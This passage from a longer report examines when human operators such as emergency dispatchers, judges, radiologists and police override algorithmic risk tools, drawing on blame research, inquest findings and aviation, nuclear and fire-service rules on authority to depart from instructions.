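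Judicial elections provide clearer evidence that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual decisions soon afterwards. The number of defendants who committed offences or missed court changed little. The judges had no obvious reason to think the tool was more accurate in the weeks before an election, but they did have good reason to fear bad press about someone they had released.

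### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

Operators who expect more blame for overriding advice seem to be right, at least about juries. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

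The doctor who accepted advice to give the usual dose scored 5.77, and the one who rejected it scored 3.87. But the doctor who rejected it also departed from normal practice, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose is fairer. Doctors who gave the usual dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the larger dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. At either dose, doctors who agreed with the AI scored 1.22 points higher.

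Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and found the same pattern, but the advantage had shrunk to 0.42 points. They also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors rated a colleague who accepted advice to provide usual care at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. Experts may therefore be no more forgiving of an override than lay people. When the AI recommended unusual care, both Americans and Germans judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable.

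A radiologist's missed diagnosis is a closer parallel to a dispatcher's missed cardiac arrest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits over missed diagnoses. In one case, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had detected the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

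By these figures, jurors punish a miss about one and a half times as often if the radiologist overrode the AI. If a dispatcher expected the same penalty, a blame ratio of 28 would become 42 and her threshold would fall from 3.4% to 2.3%, which is not quite low enough to change her decision at 2.1%. The penalty researchers have measured is much smaller than the illustrative ratio of 100 implies, though a dispatcher may have more to fear from her employer or the newspapers than from a jury.

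Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when jurors knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks many people assume AI gets everything right. An investigator who knows only that a Copenhagen dispatcher ignored a warning might make the same assumption, although more than four in five warnings are false.

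The radiologist's workflow also affects how people assign blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI had flagged the scan but the radiologist found no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. Recording a judgement before seeing the tool's output may therefore protect operators from blame as well as make them look at the evidence, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of deciding first from that of looking twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help a radiologist when the AI had missed the problem.

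Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, as saying, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He argued that this pushes radiologists to agree with the AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and worry for patients. The experiments measured how jurors react, not whether radiologists change their decisions in response. Participants also read a short description alone, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case. Every story ended in harm, whereas overrides that turn out well don't lead to lawsuits.

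### The moral crumple zone

Following a tool does not fully protect an operator from blame either. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if she had little control over what went wrong. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argued that an operator who absorbs blame protects the technology and the organisations behind it at her own expense.

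One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They then made the accident worse by reducing the flow of cooling water. Their decision was a mistake, but someone else had designed the panel that misled them. Another example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they had seldom flown by hand at that height. The public could easily remember the pilots' errors and forget how suddenly they had had to take over from the autopilot.

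Following a tool gives only partial protection from blame, so the evidence for that protection does not necessarily contradict Elish's idea. Half the mock jurors still sided against a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake. They judged only the radiologist, so the experiment does not show how people would divide the blame if they could also hold the hospital or the software company responsible. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and they do not show how common the pattern is.

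A dispatcher can easily become a moral crumple zone. Someone else chose the software, set its warning threshold and decided how many false warnings to accept, but she can be blamed if she ignores a correct warning, or if she follows a false one and another patient dies waiting for the ambulance. Expecting blame either way may make her less willing to work with the tool at all, an effect that the blame ratio alone does not capture.

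### VioGén and the Spanish police

Spanish police have used a risk-scoring system called VioGén to protect women from violent partners since 2007. It had covered more than 831,500 women and produced over seven million assessments by 2025, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). An officer fills in a questionnaire about the woman's case and the software assigns a risk level. *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the official statistics, lists four levels from low to extreme, each with protective measures that the police must carry out.

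Eticas, an organisation that examines public algorithms, reports in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces that figure to a 2014 study, so it predates the version of the system that took effect in June 2025.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, in Madrid, as low in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The outcome alone does not prove that the officers should have raised the score. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were in the group facing little risk. Most officers who accept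 such a rating will never hear of another attack.

In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026), the law professor Daniel Martínez Cristóbal argues that fear of blame explains much of this deference. He says that a public employee who contradicts the software has to justify herself in writing and carries the whole responsibility if she is wrong. If she follows it and someone is hurt, her superiors can treat the error as a fault in the protocol. The same uneven blame makes a dispatcher's threshold depend on her screen. But he bases his argument on laws, audits and other documents, and does not measure what officers fear.

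Officers may also have kept 95% of the scores for other reasons. They may have agreed with most of them. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, officers could raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score too high also counted as having kept it. Raising a score also creates work, since a higher level brings more protective measures. According to a summary of Eticas's audit in the same database, Eticas found that officers raised scores even less often when they felt overworked. The summary also warns that officers without clear instructions on when to intervene may bring bias back into the system. Without such instructions, an officer cannot know in advance whether her superiors will consider a change to the score reasonable.

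### Supervisor approval and the freedom to override

Some employers require workers to get permission before overriding an algorithm. At the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, the highest risk scores lead to an investigation by default, and a call worker who wants to close the report instead needs a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers still rejected many wrong scores. Their study did not compare the hotline with one without the rule, and some workers may have let a wrong score stand because asking was too much trouble.

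A supervisor's approval can also make an override safer for the worker, because the supervisor then shares the responsibility. Whether requiring approval encourages or discourages overrides probably depends on how supervisors respond. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022), which drew on interviews with workers at the same agency and observations of them, found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much they relied on the score. In emergency dispatch, approval would have to come within seconds, so a supervisor busy with another call would in effect refuse it.

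Psychological safety means feeling able to speak up or admit mistakes without punishment. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, measured it among 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that used the same AI triage tool. They asked whether the nurses felt able to use, question or report concerns about the tool's recommendations without fear of blame. Nurses who felt safer viewed using the tool more favourably. A nurse one standard deviation above average in psychological safety was about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable, with the other measured factors held constant (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.51).

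This should somewhat reassure managers who worry that staff will stop using a tool if they feel free to reject it. The study does not show that psychological safety improves decisions, because the researchers did not record overrides or check whether the tool was right. They also used a single questionnaire for everything, so nurses who liked their workplace may have given favourable answers throughout. Psychological safety varied among nurses but hardly at all between hospitals, so the study offers little evidence about how a hospital could increase it.

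The same nurses' fears about errors and legal responsibility had a less certain effect. Nurses who had a good opinion of the tool seemed to have a weaker intention to use it when they saw more risk, but the effect was small and its confidence interval included zero.

TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 poll of 202 American nurses by the market research company Black Book Research. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, while 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions and 51% said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. A third said they had become less willing to report a near miss, which would leave their hospitals with less information about the tools' mistakes.

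The poll is small and commercial, and TechTarget does not say how Black Book chose the nurses. Even a random sample of this size would give the 38% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The questions covered many kinds of AI, including software for staffing and documentation, and not all the nurses worked in emergency care. The figure is evidence that some nurses have this worry, but weaker evidence of how common it is among triage nurses.

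### When making overrides harder is justified

Managers can reasonably reply that if people usually make worse decisions when they override a tool, an employer may be right to make overriding harder. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, supports this view because it found that most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. A judge who had to write a report on each override might override less often and do less harm.

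Whether discouraging overrides reduces harm depends on how bad a missed arrest is compared with a wasted response. At the invented dispatch centre described earlier, dispatchers overrode 104 warnings in a month. They were right 98 times and missed six arrests. Suppose that having to fill in a new form stops half of these overrides at random. Dispatchers then miss three fewer arrests but send 49 more wasted responses. If a missed arrest is as bad as 28 wasted responses, the form prevents net harm equal to 35 wasted responses. If a missed arrest is only as bad as ten, the form causes net harm equal to 19.

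An obstacle to overriding does more good if it stops wrong overrides and allows right ones. Suppose the service instead requires dispatchers to ask the caller one more question about breathing before they override, and this stops five of the six wrong overrides but only 20 of the 98 right ones. At the ratio of 28, the rule prevents net harm equal to 120 false responses. A form, by contrast, gives the dispatcher no new evidence about the patient. It is likely to stop dispatchers who are busy or afraid of their managers, and they are not necessarily the ones who are wrong.

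Paperwork has another disadvantage, which blame for missed arrests does not share. A dispatcher who is certain that a warning is false has no reason to fear missing an arrest, but she still has to fill in the form. Let *F* be the cost to her of overriding, whatever the outcome. She now follows the warning when

$$p > \frac{b-F}{b+B}$$

With *b* at 1 and *B* at 28, if she minds filling in a form half as much as being blamed for a wasted response, her threshold falls from 3.4% to 1.7%, and she follows the warning in the 2.1% case. If she minds the form more than that blame, the threshold falls below zero and she follows every warning. She would then send a full response to a man with a sprained ankle because his wife had mentioned last year's collapse, even though people are most likely to be right when they override warnings in cases like this.

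Judges in Kentucky could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk". Their decisions still changed considerably, so a small obstacle may be enough for an employer to influence people. A dispatcher could give a reason just as quickly by pressing one of a few buttons, or do so after the call if pressing a button during it would delay help.

Making overrides harder also makes sense only if the tool's threshold was well chosen. Before the Kentucky law, judges had spared 32% of defendants from money bail, but the legislature set the threshold so that leniency was recommended in 90% of cases. Matching the judges' existing practice would have meant recommending leniency only for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The same scores could have supported either threshold, and making overrides harder would have pushed judges towards whichever one the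 legislature picked. An emergency service should therefore decide how many false responses it will accept for each cardiac arrest found, and check that its tool's threshold reflects this, before it makes dispatchers justify overriding the tool.

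## Recording, reviewing and explaining individual decisions

An ambulance service will probably investigate if a patient dies after a dispatcher ignored a cardiac arrest warning, because the log shows the unheeded warning. But nothing in the log looks wrong if a dispatcher follows a false warning and another patient dies waiting for that ambulance. Following the warning was also a decision, and that patient's family has just as much right to know why the crew went elsewhere.

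Medicine has a similar imbalance. Heaton (2019), in *Operational risk, omissions and liability in policing*, writes that doctors faced punishment for missed diagnoses far more often than for any other type of error. If a service reviews only the decisions in which operators override the tool, they learn that following it is safer for them, whatever they hear on the call.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

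People tend to think less of a decision that turned out badly, even if it was sensible at the time, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew about the 8% risk in both versions, so they learned nothing from his death about how well the doctor had decided.

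Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

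Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more likely once people know that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know how it ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, which used four events, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had been told it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

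Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they could not fully do so. Telling a reviewer to ignore a patient's death is therefore unlikely to stop it from affecting their judgment.

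Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a public record of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found an overall effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. The evidence for outcome bias is firmer, at least in this kind of experiment.

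Even a moderate hindsight bias could make a reviewer judge a good override to be a mistake. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. In the earlier example, a caller counts slow, regular breaths and the probability of an arrest falls to 2.1%, below the service's threshold of 3.4%. If the patient turns out to have been in arrest, a reviewer who doubles the odds will think the probability was about 4.2% and conclude that the dispatcher should have followed the warning.

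The outcome of a decision is sometimes fair evidence of its quality. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision. The less a service records about a decision, the more its reviewers have to rely on the outcome.

### The College of Policing's risk principles

The College of Policing's *Risk* (2013), official guidance for police forces in England and Wales, sets out ten principles for officers and staff who must decide under uncertainty. Under this guidance, reviewers should avoid outcome bias by judging a decision on how it was made, since a good outcome does not prove that the decision was good. They should also apply the professional standards of the time.

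A decision passes the test if a body of officers with similar rank, specialism or experience would have made a similar one in the same circumstances, even if most officers would disagree with it. Under the tenth principle, an officer whose decision passes deserves her organisation's active support, even if someone came to harm. South Yorkshire Police's *Risk* adopts the guidance as the force's own policy, with no exceptions.

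This is close to the organisational backing described in earlier sections, because the promise is made before anyone knows which officer will need it. But the promise depends on the officer showing that her decision was defensible. The College's criteria for a defensible decision include collecting all available information, following policy and using reliable assessment methods where they exist. A dispatcher who overrides software 80 seconds into a call may appear to have done none of these.

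The College says that the normal standards of decision-making cannot be expected in an emergency, and that risk tools can "enhance professional judgement but not replace it". A service could make the promise clearer by stating in its policy when operators may override the tool, so that a reasonable override complies with it. The service should also explain what support means, since the tenth principle doesn't define it. An operator might want to know whether she can keep working during a review and who will help her prepare for an inquest.

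### What to record

The record of a decision should give a reviewer what the operator saw and heard. The software can capture nearly all of it. The table uses the override from the earlier example, with invented details.

| What to record | Example | Who or what records it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and alert threshold | Version 4.2, standard threshold | Software |
| The tool's output, and whether it was running | Running throughout, warning at 1 min 20 s | Software |
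| What the screen displayed | Warning without reasons | Software |
| What the dispatcher heard and asked | Recording of the call | Phone system |
| Conditions in the control room | Six calls waiting, two ambulances free | Dispatch system |
| What she did, and when | Lower-priority ambulance at 2 min 5 s | Dispatch system |
| Her main reason | "Caller counted normal breaths" | Dispatcher, with one button |

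The record should include the software version, because an update can change which calls produce a warning. It also has to show whether the tool found nothing or was not running; dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial often could not tell the difference. The Corti system that Sujan and colleagues planned to study in Wales adds important cues from the conversation to the call history, alongside the operator's notes. The history should show who or what added each entry. Otherwise, a reviewer may assume that the operator noticed a cue that only the software picked up.

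Dispatchers should give a reason whether they follow a warning or override it. Asking only about overrides would push them towards following the tool, like the form in the earlier example. The options for following might include "nothing to suggest the warning is wrong" and "not sure, chose the safer response". Copenhagen's dispatchers had about eleven warnings a day combined, so giving reasons would take them less than a minute a day in total.

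A dispatcher who is coaching chest compressions can press the button after the call, but should do so before she learns what happened to the patient. The College warns that people may see a record made after harm as an attempt to influence the inquiry, or even as falsification. The software should therefore record the time of the entry and keep later additions separate. The entry is still weak evidence, because people do not always know why they made a decision, so reviewers should give more weight to the recording.

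A record is useful only if the right people can see it. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chloe Ellis* concerns a patient whom an emergency department diagnosed with a viral illness and sent home. She later collapsed there and died the same day. The inquest heard that hospitals could see the results of online assessments by NHS 111, England's health advice service, only if someone commissioned that access. Operators also need to know who can see their records, because those who expect managers to use them in performance reviews may choose whichever reason sounds best.

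### One override and one compliant decision

Suppose two dispatchers, Carla and Dana, each receive a cardiac arrest warning. As in the earlier example, Carla's caller counts her husband's slow, regular breaths. Carla therefore overrides the warning and sends an ambulance at lower priority. The man is in cardiac arrest, and he dies.

Like the woman in an earlier example, Dana's caller is describing her husband's collapse last year. Her husband then takes the phone, but Dana still follows the warning and sends the full response to a man with a sprained ankle. Across the city, a woman with chest pain waits 15 minutes longer for an ambulance and dies.

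The same review can deal with both. The reviewers receive each record and recording up to the moment of the decision, mixed with calls that ended well, so that they cannot guess the outcome from a call's selection for review. They first work out what the dispatcher knew. On Carla's evidence, the probability of an arrest was about 2.1%. Dana's patient was talking, so could not have been in cardiac arrest.

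Next, the reviewers ask experienced dispatchers what they would have done, without telling them what Carla or Dana did. The panel should not be too small. If 30% of competent dispatchers would have made Carla's decision, a panel of five would include none of them about 17% of the time, and a panel of ten about 3% of the time.

At a threshold of 3.4%, Carla's decision was right on the evidence she had. Dana's was wrong, but the panel may say they would have done the same because managers reprimanded a colleague last month for missing an arrest. In that case the service has to change how it treats missed arrests, because retraining Dana alone would leave her peers with the same reason to follow a warning they know is false.

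The reviewers learn the outcomes only after that, and then ask whether a different decision would have changed them. A coroner, an official who investigates unexplained deaths, considered the decision separately from its effect on the outcome in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Kenneth Cully Prevention of future deaths report* (2026). Dr Cully had a catastrophic bleed and stopped responding before help arrived. The coroner found that, based on what was known at that point, his call should have been in category 1, the most urgent. But given how far away the nearest available ambulance was, she did not find that upgrading the call would have prevented his death.

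The answers may be the other way round for Carla. Her decision was reasonable, but following the warning might have saved the man. The service should defend her and still tell his family that a different decision could have saved him. For Dana, the service has to find out whether the woman would have lived if the ambulance had arrived 15 minutes sooner. The answer affects what the service owes the woman's family, but not how good Dana's decision was.

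### Just culture and its critics

In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain accountable for recklessness. The psychologist James Reason described how to separate the two in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reviewers ask whether the person intended harm or knowingly broke clear, workable rules. If not, they apply a substitution test by asking whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have acted the same way in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual is inappropriate.

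Carla passes this test. A dispatcher who muted every warning for a whole shift because the sound annoyed her would fail it, even if no patient was harmed. Many cases are less clear. For example, a dispatcher may have gradually stopped asking about breathing when no warning appears, because the software is usually right. The safety engineer David Marx called such habits at-risk behaviour and thought employers should respond with coaching instead of punishment.

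The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between honest error and recklessness rather than find it, so an organisation has to decide who has the authority to draw it. A manager who chose the software has an interest in finding the operator at fault. Knowing that someone died can also make an ordinary shortcut look reckless. Dekker came to favour a restorative approach, which starts by asking who has been hurt (which may include the operator), what they need and who is responsible for meeting that need.

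Other critics think a no-blame approach can go too far. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals should penalise staff who persistently ignore basic safety rules, such as cleaning their hands. By the same reasoning, a dispatcher who is trained and has enough time but keeps skipping a required question about breathing should eventually face consequences. The substitution test would not detect this if all her colleagues skip the question too.

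These objections are good reasons to have someone outside the management line lead the review and to keep the outcome hidden as long as possible. Sujan and colleagues planned to ask 15 to 20 Welsh ambulance staff, including operators, managers and risk specialists, how a service should investigate incidents involving AI. Staff who may face such a review are well placed to say whether they would trust it.

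### What English services told families

English inquests give examples of what families hear when a triage tool fails. Call handlers for 999, the emergency number, and NHS 111 work through scripted questions on a computer, which then determines the response. NHS Digital (2021) describes one such system, NHS Pathways, as clinical decision support software that all NHS 111 providers and some 999 ambulance trusts use. According to DAC Beachcroft's *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026), a coroner who thinks an investigation has revealed a risk of further deaths must report it to whoever may be able to act. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* found 11 such reports about NHS Pathways since 2015.

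According to Patient Safety Learning (2021), the 111 algorithm did not detect that Hannah Royle, an autistic 16-year-old, was seriously ill, and she went into cardiac arrest while her parents were driving her to hospital. Her father said he regretted calling 111 instead of driving straight to hospital. The coroner said her death had exposed a risk that people were being misled about what the system and its staff could do. An NHS spokesperson said the NHS would act on the findings "where necessary". That response would have told Hannah's parents little about what went wrong or what would change.

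Hannah Royle's family also had to wait. She died on 1 July 2020, and the inquest ended in July 2021. The *Hannah Royle Prevention of future deaths report* (Henderson, 2021) addressed the coroner's concerns to four organisations, including the ambulance service. NHS Digital's reply is dated 7 December 2021, 17 months after her death.

Some services have been more direct. A coroner found that the 111 algorithm had not properly assessed the breathing of Oscar Keenan, a one-month-old baby who died of sepsis in 2024. BBC News' *Coroner raises concerns over 111 after baby death* reports that the ambulance service's chief executive apologised and said an ambulance should have been sent. This told the family which decision was wrong. NHS England was less direct in its *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a reply to a coroner about the death of Drew Greaves-Pimblett. The reply opens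 with kind words that would apply to any death, offering condolences and an assurance that NHS England has "listened to and reflected upon" the concerns, before it addresses them.

Telling a family only that staff followed the protocol can leave out the most important fact, which is what the protocol itself omitted. The law firm Browne Jacobson describes two men who died of head injuries after long waits for an ambulance, one of nearly eight hours. The call-taking protocol had put them in a category with a two-hour target. It did not take into account whether a patient with a persistently bleeding head injury was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding harder to stop. A call handler could have followed every step correctly, so a review that checked only for staff mistakes would have missed this omission.

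Even a scripted tool can be difficult for outsiders to assess. In July 2022, Theo Tuikubulau's mother told call handlers that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026) states that this led to a category 1 response under one triage system, MPDS, and a category 2 response under another, NHS Pathways. The coroner later received a case review from the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, the body behind MPDS, which therefore has a stake in that system. According to the report, the review confirmed that the MPDS calls had the right category but could not comment on the NHS Pathways calls.

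### When nobody knows why the software gave a warning

People can read a scripted tool's questions and rules, but nobody can say exactly why software like Copenhagen's gave a warning. Amann and colleagues argue that a dispatcher who disagrees with such software has no information with which to justify her choice. This seems too strong, because Carla can point to the breaths her caller counted even if she doesn't know why the software gave its warning. Amann and colleagues also say that dispatchers usually won't have to explain to anyone how they used the system, which is true of most calls but not after a death.

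Methods for explaining an opaque model afterwards often build a simpler model that roughly imitates it. Amann and colleagues warn that the imitation may be inaccurate for some calls and may rely on different features from the original. A service should therefore not rely on such a method to tell a family that the software reacted to the word "collapsed". It could instead remove the word from a copy of the call and run the copy through the exact version of the software used on the day. If the warning disappears, the service can say that the software would not have given it without that word. It still cannot say that the word was the only cause, since the rest of the call may have mattered too. The service may have to secure access to that version in its contract with the company.

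In an honest explanation, the service could tell the family of Carla's patient that the software gave a warning, that about one in six such warnings is correct, and that nobody knows exactly what set this one off. It could say that Carla asked about his breathing, and that the answer made an arrest seem much less likely, so she sent an ambulance at lower priority. The service should add that people very often mistake gasping for breathing, because the man's wife may otherwise think she caused his death by counting wrongly.

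The hardest part to explain is that the service accepts some deaths like this one. If dispatchers override the algorithm in 100 calls like Carla's, they avoid about 98 unnecessary responses and miss about two cardiac arrests. The family may never agree that this is reasonable, and hearing it may make them angrier. But once they know, they can challenge the policy as well as the dispatcher who applied it.

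The public should be able to see these figures before anything goes wrong. A service could publish how many warnings its software gives each year, how many are false, how many arrests it misses and how many unnecessary responses the service will accept to find one more arrest. After a death, a false-warning rate published a year earlier will sound less like an excuse than one the service is only then mentioning for the first time. Knowing the rate might also make people more lenient, as it did the mock jurors described earlier.

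### Using reviews to improve the tool and training

Reviewing an override can reveal a fault in the tool, a gap in the operator's training, or neither. If the software misinterpreted a caller's speech because of an accent, its developer needs the recording. If a dispatcher mistook gasping for normal breathing, her colleagues could use the call for training. If she relied on information the software had no access to, such as a second caller's account, the tool may need no change.

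Some deaths point to a fault in the tool's questions. Patient Safety Learning describes how Roman Barr, who had an asthma attack in December 2023, had bluish lips at the time of the first call, but the triage did not identify this. His father had told the call handler that Roman had a darker skin tone, which makes some colour changes harder to see. More practice in reading out the same questions might not have helped. The coroner's report, *Roman Barr* (Lee, 2026), went to the NHS Pathways team as well as to the government and the health regulator. Health Business reports that, after six-year-old Sebastian Hibberd died, a coroner called for better training of call handlers. He had also heard that the algorithm would not "adequately assist" them without changes.

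When retraining the software, developers should label warnings as true or false using patients' actual outcomes where they can, and blinded reviewers' judgments where treatment may have changed the outcome. They should not treat an override as proof that a warning was false. At the invented dispatch centre described earlier, dispatchers overrode 104 warnings in a month and were right about 98 of them. If the developer retrained the software with all 104 labelled as false alarms, it would mislabel six of the month's 59 flagged arrests, and the software would learn to miss the same kinds of arrests as the dispatchers.

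If a service sends its developer only the overrides that ended in death, the obvious remedy is to make the software warn more often, which will also give dispatchers more false warnings. The College recommends regularly reviewing decisions that led to benefit as well as harm, because most decisions succeed and people learn more from those. A dispatch centre could do this by including a random sample of followed warnings and successful overrides. Dana's call could have been in that sample even if the woman with chest pain had survived and nobody had complained.

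When a review leads to a change in the software, the service should tell operators what changed and roughly how accurate the new version is. The dispatcher whose call prompted the change should hear about it too. If she reports a strange warning and never gets an answer, she may not bother to report the next one.

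## Laws and professional rules on authority to override

A law or professional rule is harder to abandon than an employer's promise. An ambulance service that promises to defend its dispatchers' reasonable decisions can break that promise when newspapers report a death. Laws and professional rules can give an operator authority to depart from an instruction, protect her from punishment afterwards, require her to report what she did, or require her to obey the tool. Authority does not always come with protection, so a nurse may be allowed to override a sepsis alert and still lose her job for it.

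### Pilots and nuclear operators

American pilots had emergency authority long before they received advice from AI. Under federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. If an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. For example, if smoke fills the cabin, she can leave her assigned altitude without waiting for a controller's permission. A related rule requires her to tell the controller as soon as possible, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask her for a written report. Airline pilots must send one within ten days of returning to their home base, even if nobody asks.

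Pilots' protection from penalties after an emergency is weaker than their authority to break rules during one. The FAA can argue later that there was no emergency, or that the pilot deviated further from the rules than the emergency required. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, has also rejected the emergency defence when a pilot's own carelessness caused the emergency. Pilots who report a violation to NASA within ten days can often avoid a penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent, so a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose to save her passengers has to rely on the emergency rule.

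American nuclear power plants operate under licences with detailed technical limits, such as how many backup pumps must be working. In 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted 10 CFR 50.54(x), which lets a plant depart from these limits in an emergency. A plant may do so only when it must act at once to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is "immediately apparent". Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure in advance. The plant must notify the commission within an hour and send a written report within 60 days.

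The words "immediately apparent" keep the plant from being judged in hindsight. An engineer with a month to study the accident may find a permitted action that would have worked, but this does not put the plant in breach if nobody in the control room could have been expected to see it. A service could apply the same test to a dispatcher who overrides a warning and later learns of a question she might have asked.

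The nuclear rule gives authority to the company that holds the license, and the senior operator approves the departure on its behalf. The company therefore cannot easily claim afterwards that the operator acted alone. But the nuclear and aviation rules mainly determine what the regulator will accept, and neither prevents an employer from punishing someone who used it.

### Operational discretion in UK fire services

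In July 2008, Alison Hume fell down a collapsed mine shaft in Ayrshire, Scotland, and lay injured for hours while firefighters waited for a police mountain rescue team. The firefighters had ropes and harnesses, but their service had reserved these for rescuing its own staff, and senior officers at the scene kept to that policy. Hume died soon after the police team brought her out. The sheriff who investigated her death concluded that a quicker rescue might have saved her, and criticised the officers for following procedure too rigidly.

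National guidance for UK fire services now gives commanders "operational discretion" to depart from a procedure in rare or exceptional circumstances, when following it strictly would prevent them from resolving the incident or when no procedure fits. They might do this to save a life, to stop the incident from getting worse, or because members of the public may put themselves in danger if crews do nothing. They have to weigh the likely benefit against the risk to their crews, and they should record their reasons.

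This guidance is not a statute, so a commander's protection depends largely on her own service, as it does for police officers under the College of Policing's risk principles. Permission to depart from a procedure also does little to help someone at the bottom of a shaft if commanders are afraid to use it. The officers in Ayrshire had complied with their instructions, so a review of only departures from procedure would have found nothing wrong.

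### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. When two equipped aircraft approach each other, their systems coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

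An air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone, with some of his equipment switched off for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The co-pilot pointed this out, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided about 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction.

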